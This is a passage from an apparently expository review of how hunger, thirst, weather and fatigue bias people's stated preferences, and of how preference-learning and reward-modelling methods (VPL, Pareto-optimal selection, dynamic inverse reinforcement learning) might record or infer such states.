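These predictors were judging for other people, as chatbot raters do. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar error in an experiment with coffee mugs. People who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. If ownership is treated as the state, the owners' error was 46% of the gap between the actual selling and buying prices, and the buyers' error was 44%. Matching a rater's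 state to the user's might therefore improve judgments made on someone else's behalf, though neither experiment involved rating text.

### How large is α?

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also asked 298 fresh workers to predict how many extra tasks they would do for $3 once tired. The workers predicted 22.1 on average and later chose 17.0, an overestimate of 30%. α is the error divided by the gap between the number of tasks workers would do when fresh and when tired, instead of by the 17.0 they chose. If willingness to work rises in proportion to pay, fresh workers would have done about 32 tasks for $3, so the gap is about 15 tasks and α is about a third. If willingness rises only with the square root of pay, the gap shrinks to about 9 tasks and α rises to 0.56.

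Uncertainty inflates these figures because the workers had not yet been tired when they made their predictions. The bonus for an accurate prediction lowers the figures, because workers could earn it by choosing the number they had predicted.

| Experiment | Forecast | Approximate α |
|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen | Hungry people choosing for when they are full | 0.31 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Full people choosing for when they are hungry | 0.42–0.44 |
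| Augenblick and Rabin | People's own willingness to work | 0.27–0.53 |
| Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch | Fresh workers' own choices when tired | 0.34–0.56 |
| Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch | Tired predictors' guesses about others | 0.23–0.41 |

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch quote the range given here for Augenblick and Rabin, and they estimate the range for tired predictors with their own statistical model. The upper end of the range for tired predictors assumes that the disutility of effort rises with the square of the number of tasks.

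Since overcorrecting can be worse than not correcting, a designer with no data on a particular customer should choose a figure near the bottom of the range, such as 0.3. Correcting by 0.3 would reduce the error for any true α above about 0.18, which includes every value in the table. But the table's values are group averages, and some people may project much less. For a customer who forecasts perfectly, the same correction would create an error equal to 43% of the difference between the two states.

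### Hunger, money and music

A learner that records hunger has to decide which answers need the label. Loewenstein expected that ordinary hunger would not change choices between money now and money later. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested this with 50 people. Each person came in twice, once within two hours of eating and once after a ten-hour fast, in random order. They chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and the rewards were chocolate bars, money and song downloads.

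Skrynka and Vincent summarised each person's patience as a half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its present value. Fasting cut the median half-life from 35 days to 3 for food, from 90 to 40 for money and from 40 to 12 for music. On their logarithmic scale, the effect on money and music was about a quarter of the effect on food. By these medians, £20 due in 90 days is worth about £10 now to a person who has eaten and about £6 to the same person after a fast.

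The result for food partly reflects a real difference in preference, since chocolate now would relieve hunger and chocolate next month would not. Music can't relieve hunger, so the result for music suggests a more general impatience. Skrynka and Vincent compared six accounts of how hunger might affect choices about different rewards, including one in which it changes only food choices and another in which it also affects money because money buys food. The account in which hunger has a large effect on food choices and a smaller effect on all others fitted the data far better than the other five.

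The rewards were hypothetical, and other experiments have produced conflicting results. Skrynka and Vincent cite one by de Ridder and colleagues in which hungry people were more patient about money and, surprisingly, about food too. If hunger does make people less patient about money, the case for using money as a fixed measure across states is weaker. A hungry customer who offers more for a burger may want the burger more, or may care less about what the money could buy next month.

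It also suggests that hungry people in the snack experiment may have picked chocolate for the following week because hunger made them care less about distant harm to their health, rather than because they misjudged how the chocolate would taste. The bidding experiment counts against this, since its errors came from taste rather than healthiness.

### Surprises that last for hours

Matched answers can still contain attribution bias. To measure it, an experimenter has to vary the first experience and then ask everyone under the same conditions.

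Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, varied people's surprise at the task they were given. In their first experiment, 866 people listened to recorded book reviews and judged whether each was favourable. Some heard an annoying noise over the recording. Some people knew from the start which version they would get, while others found out by flipping a coin. Everyone then did eight rounds. At least eight hours later, the researchers asked participants how much more of the same task they would do for pay.

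At the highest pay, people assigned the quiet task by a coin flip were 20% more willing to continue than people who had always expected it, while people assigned the noisy task by a coin flip were 25% less willing than those who had expected it. A brief good or bad mood is an unlikely cause because hours had passed. Another group read the same instructions as the coin-flippers but had a 99% chance of getting one version of the task. They behaved like people who knew their task in advance, so the coin-flippers probably had not inferred anything about the task from the instructions.

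A second experiment followed 87 people for a week. In the first session, a coin flip decided their task, and in the second they knew they would get the same one again. By the second session, people with the quiet task had become less willing to work and people with the noisy task more willing, as one would expect if surprise at the coin flip's result had affected their first impressions and then faded. The experiment was too small to measure how much individuals differed.

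Surprise is not a bodily state, so these results don't provide a value of γ for hunger or thirst. Haggag and colleagues varied people's thirst before they tried a new drink, but one index carries a retraction notice for that article. Another catalogue lists the article under a different identifier, so the notice may concern a duplicate record.

Adhikari, Kassas and Nayga are running a new thirst experiment, described in the trial registration *Can Attribution Bias Improve Preferences for Healthy Drinks?* (2026). They plan to recruit 120 people who have drunk nothing for five hours. Half will receive a 500 ml bottle of water and half will stay thirsty, and then everyone will try a soft drink marketed as healthy. On a second day, they will bid for the same drink under rules that make it best to bid what the drink is worth to them. The researchers will also record brain activity with electrodes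 and ask whether people have had the drink between the two days, since that would replace the first experience with a newer one.

As of the registration's last update in July 2026, the researchers had not finished collecting data or posted any results. They expect bids of about 95 cents and calculate that the study can reliably detect a difference of about 21 cents. It could miss a smaller effect that would still matter to an agent placing hundreds of orders. The team also registered a related trial, *Nudging with Attribution Bias* (2026), on how thirst affects later choices between healthy and unhealthy soft drinks.

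### The costs of matching states

Questioning people while they were in the right state took a lot of work in these experiments. Read and van Leeuwen approached 240 people to be sure of finding 200 at the right time a week later. Skrynka and Vincent needed a ten-hour fast and two visits from every participant. An agent that orders lunch can wait until its customer is hungry, but it may then be too late to cook or deliver the meal. Because hunger recurs, the agent can instead use an answer the customer gave while hungry last week. A woman expecting her first child has not yet been in labour, so she can't have given an earlier answer in that state.

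Inducing a state avoids waiting for it, but only mild states are easy to justify inducing. Participants in the fasting and thirst studies gave up food or drink for a few hours, and both studies went through ethics review. Researchers can also put a volunteer's hand in ice-cold water. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had not tried this greatly underestimated the pain. Researchers can't ethically induce the pain of labour or a relapse into addiction just to improve a forecast. Experiencing a mild version may help people imagine the severe one, but their answers about the severe state are still forecasts.

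Matching also requires more data, because it divides the answers among states. If the true values were 0.42 and 0.31, finding out whether full people project more than hungry ones would take about 1,900 people per group, whereas the experiment had 50. To estimate α for one customer as precisely as the snack experiment did for a group, an agent would need about 200 answers, 50 for each combination of states. At one answer per working day, collecting them would take most of a year, and the customer's tastes may change in that time. Asking can also affect behaviour. In the effort experiment, tired workers who had earlier predicted their own choices did about 3 fewer extra tasks than those who had made no prediction.

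Even with perfect matched answers, an office manager would not know how to fill one snack bowl for the whole afternoon. In choices made a week ahead, most people want fruit just after lunch and chocolate by 4:30, so the manager has to decide whether the wishes of the full workers or the hungry ones count for more. In choices made on the day, most people want chocolate at both times. Recording hunger more accurately would not resolve this disagreement between what workers choose in advance and what they choose on the day.

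## Field records and repeated questioning of the same people

Shops and delivery services already have records of far more choices than any laboratory has collected, and each order comes with a date, a time and often an address. A preference learner can use these details to guess a customer's state from the weather, the time of day and the time since the last meal. Nobody has to answer questions, fast or come back a week later. But the learner sees only circumstances that tend to accompany a state, and it did not assign customers to those states.

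### Guessing the state from the circumstances

Suppose the lunch customer picks a burger over a salad 80% of the time when hungry and 30% of the time when full. The agent labels every choice made at 11:45 "hungry" and every choice made at 1:30 "full". The "hungry" label is right 80% of the time and the "full" label 90%. The agent then finds that the customer picks the burger in 70% of the "hungry" choices and 35% of the "full" ones. Because some states are mislabelled, the gap is 35 points instead of 50. This makes the customer's choices seem to vary less with hunger than they do, and more data labelled the same way won't correct the error.

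Mislabelling states distorts an estimate of α less, where α is the effect of the judgment state divided by the combined effect of the judgment and outcome states. If the agent makes independent errors about both states at the same rate, both estimated effects shrink by about the same factor and the estimate of α barely changes. But an agent usually has better information about a person's state when they order than when they eat. It then underestimates the effect of the outcome state more, so its estimate of α is too high.

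### Coats ordered on cold days

Researchers can look up past weather more easily than past hunger. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, matched about two million orders of cold-weather clothing and gear to the temperature on the day of the order. When that day was 30°F colder, customers were 3.95% more likely to return the item. If they normally returned 100 of every 1,000 items, that increase would mean about four more returns.

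A rise in coat orders on cold days would have been weak evidence of a mistake, because cold days tend to come together and a coat is worth more in a cold month. But customers who buy for that reason should be keener to keep the coat, so returns should stay the same or fall, whereas projection bias should make them rise.

Suppose a $100 coat will be worth $90 to a customer over its life, but would be worth $120 if every day were as cold as today. With an α of 1/2, the customer predicts a value of $105 and orders the coat, which they would not have done on an ordinary day. When the coat arrives in ordinary weather, the prediction drops to $90, and the customer returns it if the postage and trouble amount to less than $10.

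However, a return also relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. Suppose another customer opens the same coat on a mild day. The coat will be worth $110 to this customer, but would be worth $70 if every day were that mild, so the customer predicts $90 and may send back a coat worth keeping. A learner should therefore record the weather on the day of the order and the day of the return, and shouldn't treat a return as the customer's true verdict. Regret needs the same care, because people feel it in a particular later state and may also regret a sensible choice that had an unlucky outcome, such as a picnic on a day when it rained.

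Customers return many items for reasons unrelated to their tastes, such as a coat that doesn't fit or a lower price elsewhere. These returns undermine the finding only if they are more common among orders placed on cold days. That could happen if cold snaps bring in less committed customers, who return more of their purchases whatever the weather. If a cold day brought in 20% more orders, and these extra customers returned 12.4% of their purchases instead of the usual 10%, they would account for the whole effect. An agent with a long history for each customer could remove fixed differences between people by comparing the same person's orders on colder and milder days.

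Customers might also misjudge the weather instead of their tastes, expecting a hard winter because today is freezing, and returns would rise then too. An agent could correct that mistake by showing them a seasonal forecast, but a forecast could not correct a mistake about how much they will value a coat that winter.

Conlin and colleagues also fitted the projection formula to their data and estimated α at about 0.5, near the top of most of the laboratory ranges. This estimate depends on how the model relates a coat's real value to the temperature, because a catalogue company's records include orders and returns but not what the coats were worth to the people who wore them.

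### Cars, air conditioners and dryers

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles depended heavily on the weather at the time. The persistence of weather might justify some coat orders, but it explains little here, because an owner will drive a convertible through several winters whatever the weather was on the day of purchase.

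Convertible sales could rise in sunny weather partly because people who have already decided to buy one wait for a sunny day to test it. Sunshine would then change when they buy but not which car they choose, and sales should dip in the following weeks. If sales don't dip, the weather probably changed what people bought.

Salience, as well as projection bias, could explain why people buy convertibles in sunny weather. Sunshine draws attention to the folding roof, and a buyer who is thinking about the roof may forget about the small boot without misjudging how much they will enjoy either. Busse and colleagues name both salience and projection bias among the biases that could affect such purchases. An agent might correct for salience by listing the car's other features, but to correct for projection bias it would need to ask again on a grey day. With 40 million transactions, a sizeable pattern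 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the large sample doesn't help separate these two causes.

Bonan et al. (2024) found a similar pattern at an Italian online retailer, with no salesperson or experimenter present to influence customers. On warmer days people bought more air conditioners and fewer tumble dryers. Buying an air conditioner in a heatwave is often sensible, since the heat may last. The dryers are slightly better evidence of projection, because people use a dryer for years, mostly in other weather. But customers lose nothing by waiting to buy one until their washing stops drying outdoors.

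### Tired cadets and their choice of subject

Fatigue during a first experience can affect a person's memory of it, so it can be used to test for attribution bias, whereas weather at the time of purchase affects a forecast. Haggag and colleagues' study of the US Military Academy at West Point has an advantage over most field records because the academy sets first-year timetables, so students can't avoid early classes. Assignment to class times is effectively random once the researchers account for a few known differences.

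UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood* describes the data, which cover more than 18,000 students between 2001 and 2017. A required class at 7:30 a.m. cut the number of students who majored in a related subject by about 10%, for example from 50 in every 1,000 to 45. Fatigue from earlier classes had a similar effect. Each additional course a student attended before a given class lowered the chance of majoring in that class's subject by about 12%. This second result helps rule out explanations that apply only to the early morning, such as oversleeping.

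Students usually declared a major in the first term of their second year. By then the tiredness of a particular morning had long passed, so they were no longer in that state when they chose.

A student who was half asleep may also have learned less, and may sensibly avoid a subject in which they expect poor marks. The effect persisted after the researchers accounted for grades in the course and in later courses, but grades don't capture everything. Tired students probably make for a duller discussion, and the instructor may be tired too, so some students may have remembered accurately that the class was dull but wrongly blamed the subject.

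These records don't yield a value for γ. Under the attribution formula, a bad first experience lowers the later judgment by γ times the enjoyment lost to fatigue. If fatigue reduced a student's enjoyment by 10 points and γ is 0.1, the later judgment falls by 1 point. It falls by the same amount if fatigue reduced enjoyment by only 2 points and γ is 0.5. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask students during class how much they were enjoying it.

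*Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, another article by Haggag and colleagues, may have been retracted. The Shanghai listing has a retraction notice, but the entry in EconPapers, an economics index, does not. Neither is the journal's own record, so designers should leave the article's results out of any estimate of γ until it is clear from that record whether the article was retracted.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

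Field records often cover different people in different states. Asking the same person in two states removes the differences between people, but the second answer can differ for reasons other than the state. The person may have answered carelessly, learned something in between, or settled on a simpler way of deciding. The pattern of answers over several questions can help to tell these apart.

| Cause of the change | Asked twice in one sitting | Asked in a later sitting | Asked when the first state returns |
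|---|---|---|---|
| State | Same answer | Different answer if the state differs | First answer comes back |
| Noise | Answers sometimes differ | They differ about equally often | They differ about equally often |
| Learning | Mostly the same answer | Answer moves, then settles | New answer stays |
| Simplification | Mostly the same answer | Answers depend on fewer features | New answer stays, unless tiredness caused the simplification |

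Real people will show mixtures of these patterns. Two sittings are rarely enough to tell the patterns apart, because state, learning and simplification can all change a person's answers between them.

### Before, during and after labour

Loewenstein recounts that in Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 childbirth study, most of the women who had planned to avoid anaesthesia changed their minds, but only after labour began. Noise from careless answers doesn't explain this well, because it would also have produced changes of mind during pregnancy.

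Learning is a better alternative explanation for the change in preference. A woman having her first child learns during labour what the pain is like, so her new answer may be better informed. But women who had given birth before also changed their minds, and they had less to learn, although they may have forgotten some of what they once knew.

Asking women again some weeks after the birth helps to decide between the two explanations. A woman should still favour anaesthesia for another delivery if she has learned how bad labour is, but move back towards her first answer if the pain itself changed her preference. Schilbach's remark that women regret the choice afterwards suggests that the pain changed their preference. Their regret would not show that the choice made in labour was wrong, because a woman who is no longer in pain is again judging labour from a cold state, and may underestimate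 how bad it is, as she did in pregnancy.

The timing also changes the question slightly. During pregnancy, a woman considers a whole delivery without anaesthesia. After ten hours of labour, she considers only the hours that remain, and she may be exhausted and frightened as well as in pain. Any of these could explain part of the change in her answer. A preference learner that recorded only whether she wanted anaesthesia each time would lose the difference between the two questions and the state in which she answered each.

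### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied moral judgments by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

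The researchers invited participants to five sessions, up to three days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients to make people less likely to recognise a case and repeat their answer from memory. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who may be more patient or more consistent than the people who dropped out.

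When people judged the same case repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. People who took longer to answer or used more of the features were somewhat less consistent.

These averages don't show why an answer changed. Suppose two participants each see a case twice in each of five sessions and pick patient A eight times out of ten. One is unsure and picks A with a probability of 80% each time. The other always picks A when rested and B when tired, and is tired in one of the five sessions. The unsure participant's two answers within a session will disagree about 32% of the time, while the other participant's never will. The repeats within each session make this comparison possible, though a participant who tires over the 60 questions could also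 change their answer within a session.

Keswani and colleagues looked for deeper changes by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the disagreement must come from noise, because 60 answers are few for estimating the importance of eight features. People who answered repeated cases inconsistently also tended to have less stable models, as one would expect if noise affected both measures.

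The researchers then split people by whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability. The 147 people who were stable on both measures came to rely on fewer features over time, as did the 49 whose answers to repeated cases were stable but whose models were not. The 55 with stable models but unstable answers kept using many features, with little change. The remaining 153, who were unstable on both measures, used the most features and shifted their importance considerably between sessions.

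People may have come to use fewer features because they were tired of the task and saving effort, or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A designer who thinks they were tired should give more weight to the early answers, when people considered everything, while one who thinks they had worked out their preferences should trust the later answers. Methods that automatically favour recent choices suit people who are forming a view, but would give more weight to the less careful answers of people who are getting bored.

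The instability also affected AI models trained on these answers. A personal Bradley-Terry model, built on a small neural network, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. In the less stable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later answers as time passed, with a clear trend for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would make predictions bad from the start but not steadily worse, so something was changing, possibly the participants' values, effort or states.

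Choices and response times alone can't show why a person's answers change between sessions. Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons, and they asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy. To detect a state effect, researchers would also need to ask at each session how tired, hungry or upset people were, and to spread out the sessions so that each person was questioned in the same state more than once. Even then, judgments that members of the public make about hypothetical cases over two weeks may not resemble the decisions of transplant doctors.

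### Catching states as they happen

Ecological momentary assessment is the practice of sampling people's experiences during daily life, now usually by phone. The phone prompts people at fixed or random times to report how they feel and what they are doing. A prompt may reach someone in a state that no researcher could ethically cause, such as grief or the pain of a serious injury. For a preference learner, the prompt should also include a choice, such as whether the customer would want a burger at seven o'clock. The answers would then cover many combinations of judgment state and outcome state. At four answers a day, an agent would collect the 200 it needs to estimate one customer's α in 50 days instead of most of a year.

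Few people answer every prompt. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to collect emotion data in everyday settings, lists low response rates and fatigue from repeated reporting among the known problems. Missed prompts do the most harm when the state being studied causes them. For example, someone in severe pain or in the middle of an argument is unlikely to stop and fill in a scale.

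The customer in the earlier example prefers A by 3 points when hot and B by 1 point when cold, and is hot 30% of the time, so A is better by 0.2 points on average. If the customer answers 80% of prompts when cold but only 30% when hot, hot answers make up 14% of the record instead of 30%, and the average of the reported values favours B by 0.45 points.

If the agent knew both response rates, it could give more weight to answers from the state in which the customer responds less often. But to know how often the customer ignores prompts when hot, it has to know what state the customer was in when ignoring them. The customer may also answer during mild cravings but never during severe ones. Weighting would then fail, because the agent would have no answers from severe cravings and would be using answers from mild ones to represent them.

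An agent could ask afterwards, as in the day reconstruction method, where people fill in a questionnaire each evening about how they felt at different times. By then they are more likely to be calm enough to reply, but they judge the afternoon's craving from the evening's state. The same problem can arise when somebody answers a momentary prompt an hour late, so the agent should record both when it sent the question and when the reply came.

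Asking about a state can also change it. Singh and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that labelling an emotion may influence it. A customer who had not noticed being hungry may notice when prompted, and then order a snack. To measure this effect, the agent could randomly assign some customers to two prompts a day and others to eight, and compare what they order. A difference would show that the questions affect behaviour, but not whether they make people hungrier or just more aware of their hunger.

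Wearable devices could fill some of the gaps. Many watches and rings now measure heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity, and the Oura Ring uses its readings to classify the wearer as stressed, engaged, relaxed or restored. The agent might infer from a reading taken during a missed prompt that the customer was probably in a hot state. It could not infer what the customer wanted, and a racing heart can come from fear, exercise or excitement. Singh and colleagues adopt the view that emotions depend on how a person interprets bodily sensations in a particular situation, and the mental-health tracking they describe still relies on people to supply the labels. The setting in which data are collected can also skew those labels. One dataset from nurses working during the Covid-19 pandemic contains mostly negative emotions, so a model trained on it would have few examples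 of a calm nurse.

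## Machine-learning studies that record or infer the state

An agent can find out a customer's state by asking, checking the time or reading data from a smartwatch, and then use that state as an input in learning what the customer likes. Otherwise, it can try to infer the state from the customer's answers. Machine-learning researchers have built both kinds of system, but mostly to handle differences between people. The methods need some changes to handle one person whose state varies, such as someone who is hungry at noon and full at two.

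### Giving the learner a recorded state

A reward model with a recorded state has the form r(x,s), where x is the option and s is the state. A change that is the same for every dish cancels out of comparisons, so a simple model gives each dish a base score and its own hunger effect, with s running from 0 (full) to 1 (hungry). For the customer who prefers B by 1 point when cold and A by 3 points when hot, it would learn

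score of A − score of B = −1 + 4s

The straight line is an assumption. It implies that the customer is indifferent at s = 0.25, but only answers the customer gives when slightly hungry could confirm that.

Recording the state makes this customer much easier to predict. The customer is hot on 30% of occasions, and picks A 95% of the time when hot and 27% of the time when cold. An agent that ignores the state does best by always predicting B, which is right 53% of the time. An agent that predicts A when the customer is hot and B when the customer is cold is right 80% of the time.

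An agent that is unsure of the state should keep a probability rather than round it to a label. If the customer has a 40% chance of being hot when the meal arrives, A is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, even though the customer is probably cold. B is better only when the chance of being hot is below 25%, so an agent that rounded every chance below 50% to "cold" would order the wrong dish whenever the chance was between 25% and 50%.

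Designers can also use a recorded state as a reason to distrust an answer. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that chooses annotators for each item by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they are less tired and in a better mood. The system reduced labelling errors and slightly improved the models trained on the labels. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and set fatigue to lower their performance by 2% or 4%. The results therefore show that a selector can exploit such effects where they exist, but they don't measure how large the effects are in real people.

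The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and detecting breast cancer, which have right answers whatever the annotator's mood. The right lunch for a customer depends on the customer's state, so a selector that sent questions about food only to cheerful, rested people who had just eaten would miss the answers that show what hungry people want.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested how describing a user's condition changes the scores that existing reward models give. They compared the scores for identical responses with different user descriptions and with none. When the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations and another's fell by 1.12. Harry and colleagues conclude that training a chatbot on one model would teach it to prioritise vulnerable users, while training it on the other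 would teach it the opposite.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The model whose scores fell by 1.12 for the distressed user also lowered them by 1.02 for a driven, assertive one, so most of the shift came from adding any description at all. A shift that is the same for every response to a prompt also doesn't change which response scores highest. A better test would score two responses, one reassuring and one brisk, for each kind of user. If anxious users are better off with reassurance, the gap between the two scores should change with the user's state, although Harry and colleagues hold that scores should not depend on it.

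### Inferring a hidden context from several answers

Suppose the agent has no record of hunger but knows how often the customer is hungry and how they choose in each state. The probability that the customer is hungry starts at 30% and rises to 60% if they pick A over B. A second such choice, between an equivalent pair of dishes, raises it to 84%, and a third to 95%. After two such choices, the agent should put the probability of another at 85%, compared with 47% at the start.

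Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed a method (VPL) that makes this kind of inference without knowing the hidden contexts in advance. It represents the context as z, a short list of numbers, and trains two parts together. An encoder estimates z from several of one annotator's comparisons, and a reward model r(x,z) scores options given z. Training repeats four steps:

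1. The encoder reads a set of comparisons from one annotator and produces a probability distribution over z, with a mean and a spread.
2. The system draws a value of z from that distribution.
3. The reward model scores the two options in a comparison by the same annotator, and the Bradley-Terry rule turns the scores into a predicted choice.
4. The system adjusts both parts to make the annotator's actual choice more probable, minus a penalty for moving the distribution of z away from a fixed starting distribution.

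Calculating the exact probability of a choice is impractical because it requires summing over every possible z. Step 4 instead uses a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, which is much easier to compute. The penalty limits how much the encoder infers from a few answers. For a new user, the system can estimate z from only a few comparisons, without retraining the reward model.

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards could have very different scales for different values of z, which made it hard to train one system on them all. They therefore replaced each option's reward with its average chance of beating the other options, given z, which always lies between 0 and 1. But if z is a state, this rescaling hides how much more the person cares in one state than in another. For the customer choosing between A and B, averaging the rescaled scores over time would favour B,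 just as pooling the answers did, although A is worth more on average. Designers who want to average over states should use the original rewards.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the language models are now old. In one experiment, one user judged pairs of chatbot responses only by helpfulness and another judged them only by honesty, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the two agreed. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices correctly, no better than guessing, while VPL predicted 75%. With four users whose preferences partly overlapped, the figures were 53% and 61%. VPL still beat earlier methods when the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers it used to estimate z. When they flipped half, those answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the ordinary model.

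Later methods do more to account for uncertainty about z, which is useful for states because a person gives few answers in one sitting. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes z affect the score more when the evidence about the user is stronger. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each user as a mixture of preference patterns that many users share, so other people's answers can help the method learn the preferences of someone who has given few. It outperformed VPL on every dataset tested.

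### Keeping several reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, do without an encoder. Their method maintains a pool of candidate reward functions and treats each recorded preference as a test, which a candidate passes by ranking the two options correctly. It then selects candidates as follows:

1. Shuffle the preferences into a random order.
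2. Remove every candidate that fails the first preference, then every remaining candidate that fails the second, and so on. If all the remaining candidates fail a preference, keep them all.
3. When one candidate is left, or the list runs out, copy a survivor into the next pool.
4. Reshuffle and repeat until the next pool is full, then make small random changes to its members and start again.

If two preferences conflict, the one earlier in the shuffle takes priority, so different shuffles favour different contexts. The method can also select policies, which choose actions directly, instead of reward functions. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden context is Pareto-optimal, which roughly means that no other policy satisfies all the same preferences and more.

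However, a Pareto-optimal candidate may not match any real context. Suppose the lunch customer prefers burgers to salads and large portions to small ones when hungry, and the reverse when full. If the pool contains one candidate for each combination, each is selected in a quarter of the shuffles. Half of the selections therefore favor large salads or small burgers, combinations this customer never prefers. To rule these out, the agent needs to know which answers came from the same sitting. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use similar information after training, when they pick the candidate that suits a context from a small set of preferences expressed in it. In a synthetic test, this set was 2% of the size of the training data.

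In a simulated grid world, some annotators wanted the system to reach its goal through the top door and others through the bottom one. The method found a policy for each group, while the comparison method found a policy for only one. The researchers also trained reward models on a mixture of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels to distinguish the two. Their method cut the rate at which adversarial prompts succeeded from 25.1% with standard training to 17.6%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.1%.

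### When the hidden variable changes within one person

Both methods were built for differences between people, and they rely on a context that stays the same from one answer to the next. Unlike a person's identity, hunger may last only an hour or two. When VPL trains on large datasets, it matches each comparison with several random sets of the same user's other answers. If the customer gave some of those answers while hungry and others while full, the encoder would probably place the customer somewhere in between. If the customer were hungry for half the answers and hunger reversed every preference, the mixture would be no more useful than the half-flipped answers in the noise test.

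A learner that links answers by sitting also needs two hidden variables instead of one to follow a changing state, so its reward model becomes r(x, z_person, z_state). It can estimate z_person from all of a customer's answers, but has to estimate z_state anew from each sitting, perhaps using the time since the last one. In the language experiments, VPL used between two and eight answers to identify a user. Eight questions may be acceptable once but not before every lunch, and asking customers directly whether they are hungry would be quicker.

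Some recent studies separate lasting preferences from passing ones. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a long-term and a short-term description of each user and updates both from the user's responses in conversation. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) distinguishes lasting interests from those tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation, which may expire when the occasion ends. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models detect that a life event has changed a user's preferences, because a model that relies on an old preference will rank responses by what the user used to prefer.

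Favouring recent evidence works well for lasting changes. *WASP* (2026) reports that a language model predicted people's Amazon reviews best when given their latest batch of earlier reviews, slightly less well with a random older batch, and worse still with the oldest. For research abstracts, the oldest batch was slightly worse than no history at all. But hunger comes and goes, and at 11:45 the customer's most recent answer may be a request for a salad made after lunch yesterday. What they said at 11:45 yesterday is a better guide. The agent should therefore weight past answers by how recent they are and how closely the customer's state then matches their state now.

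### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Neuroscientists had to deal with changing states from the start, because an animal can't report what it wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and most early versions assumed fixed rewards. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) lets the rewards vary over time. It uses recordings of mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were short of water, and the labyrinth had a water port for them.

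The model represents the reward at each place as a sum of maps, each multiplied by a weight that drifts gradually. For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough:

reward at place x at time t = w_water(t) × water map(x) + w_home(t) × home map(x)

The fitting procedure adjusts the maps and the weights in turn to make the observed routes as probable as possible under the model, with a penalty for sudden changes in weight. The water weight started high and fell, while the home weight rose. The model predicted held-out routes much better than models with fixed rewards did.

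Ashwood and colleagues attribute the changing weights to satiation and fatigue. But the weight on home overtook the weight on water after only about six seconds, which is very little time for a mouse to tire. The port also gave water at most once every 90 seconds, according to *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026). A mouse that had just drunk might therefore have left because no more water was available. A second group of mice, which had not been deprived of water, showed no special interest in the port's location, but they had no port either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of thirst from the effect of having water to find.

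Later methods replace gradual drift with switches between goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses the same processed routes to test a model in which the chance of switching depends only on the current goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets that chance depend on the mouse's location. A mouse beside the port has probably just drunk, while one far away may have had time to become thirsty again.

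Sheng and colleagues use a small neural network with a memory of the whole route so far. They first tested it on a simulated traveller whose chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points with each barrier it met, up to 90%. The network tracked this build-up of frustration although it was not given the barrier count. On the mouse data, its predictions scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues, on a scale where values nearer zero are better. A lunch agent would benefit from a similar memory, because hunger depends on everything the customer has eaten that day.

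Collecting enough data would be harder with a customer than with a mouse. Ashwood and colleagues needed more than 100 routes, pooled from several animals, and a customer orders only one lunch a day. Researchers also choose names such as "water" and "home" after seeing the fitted rewards, so an inferred state needs checking against other evidence. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards inferred from mouse behaviour with measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and found a correlation of about 0.3, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Dopamine does not directly measure thirst or hunger, so even a much higher correlation would not identify the state.

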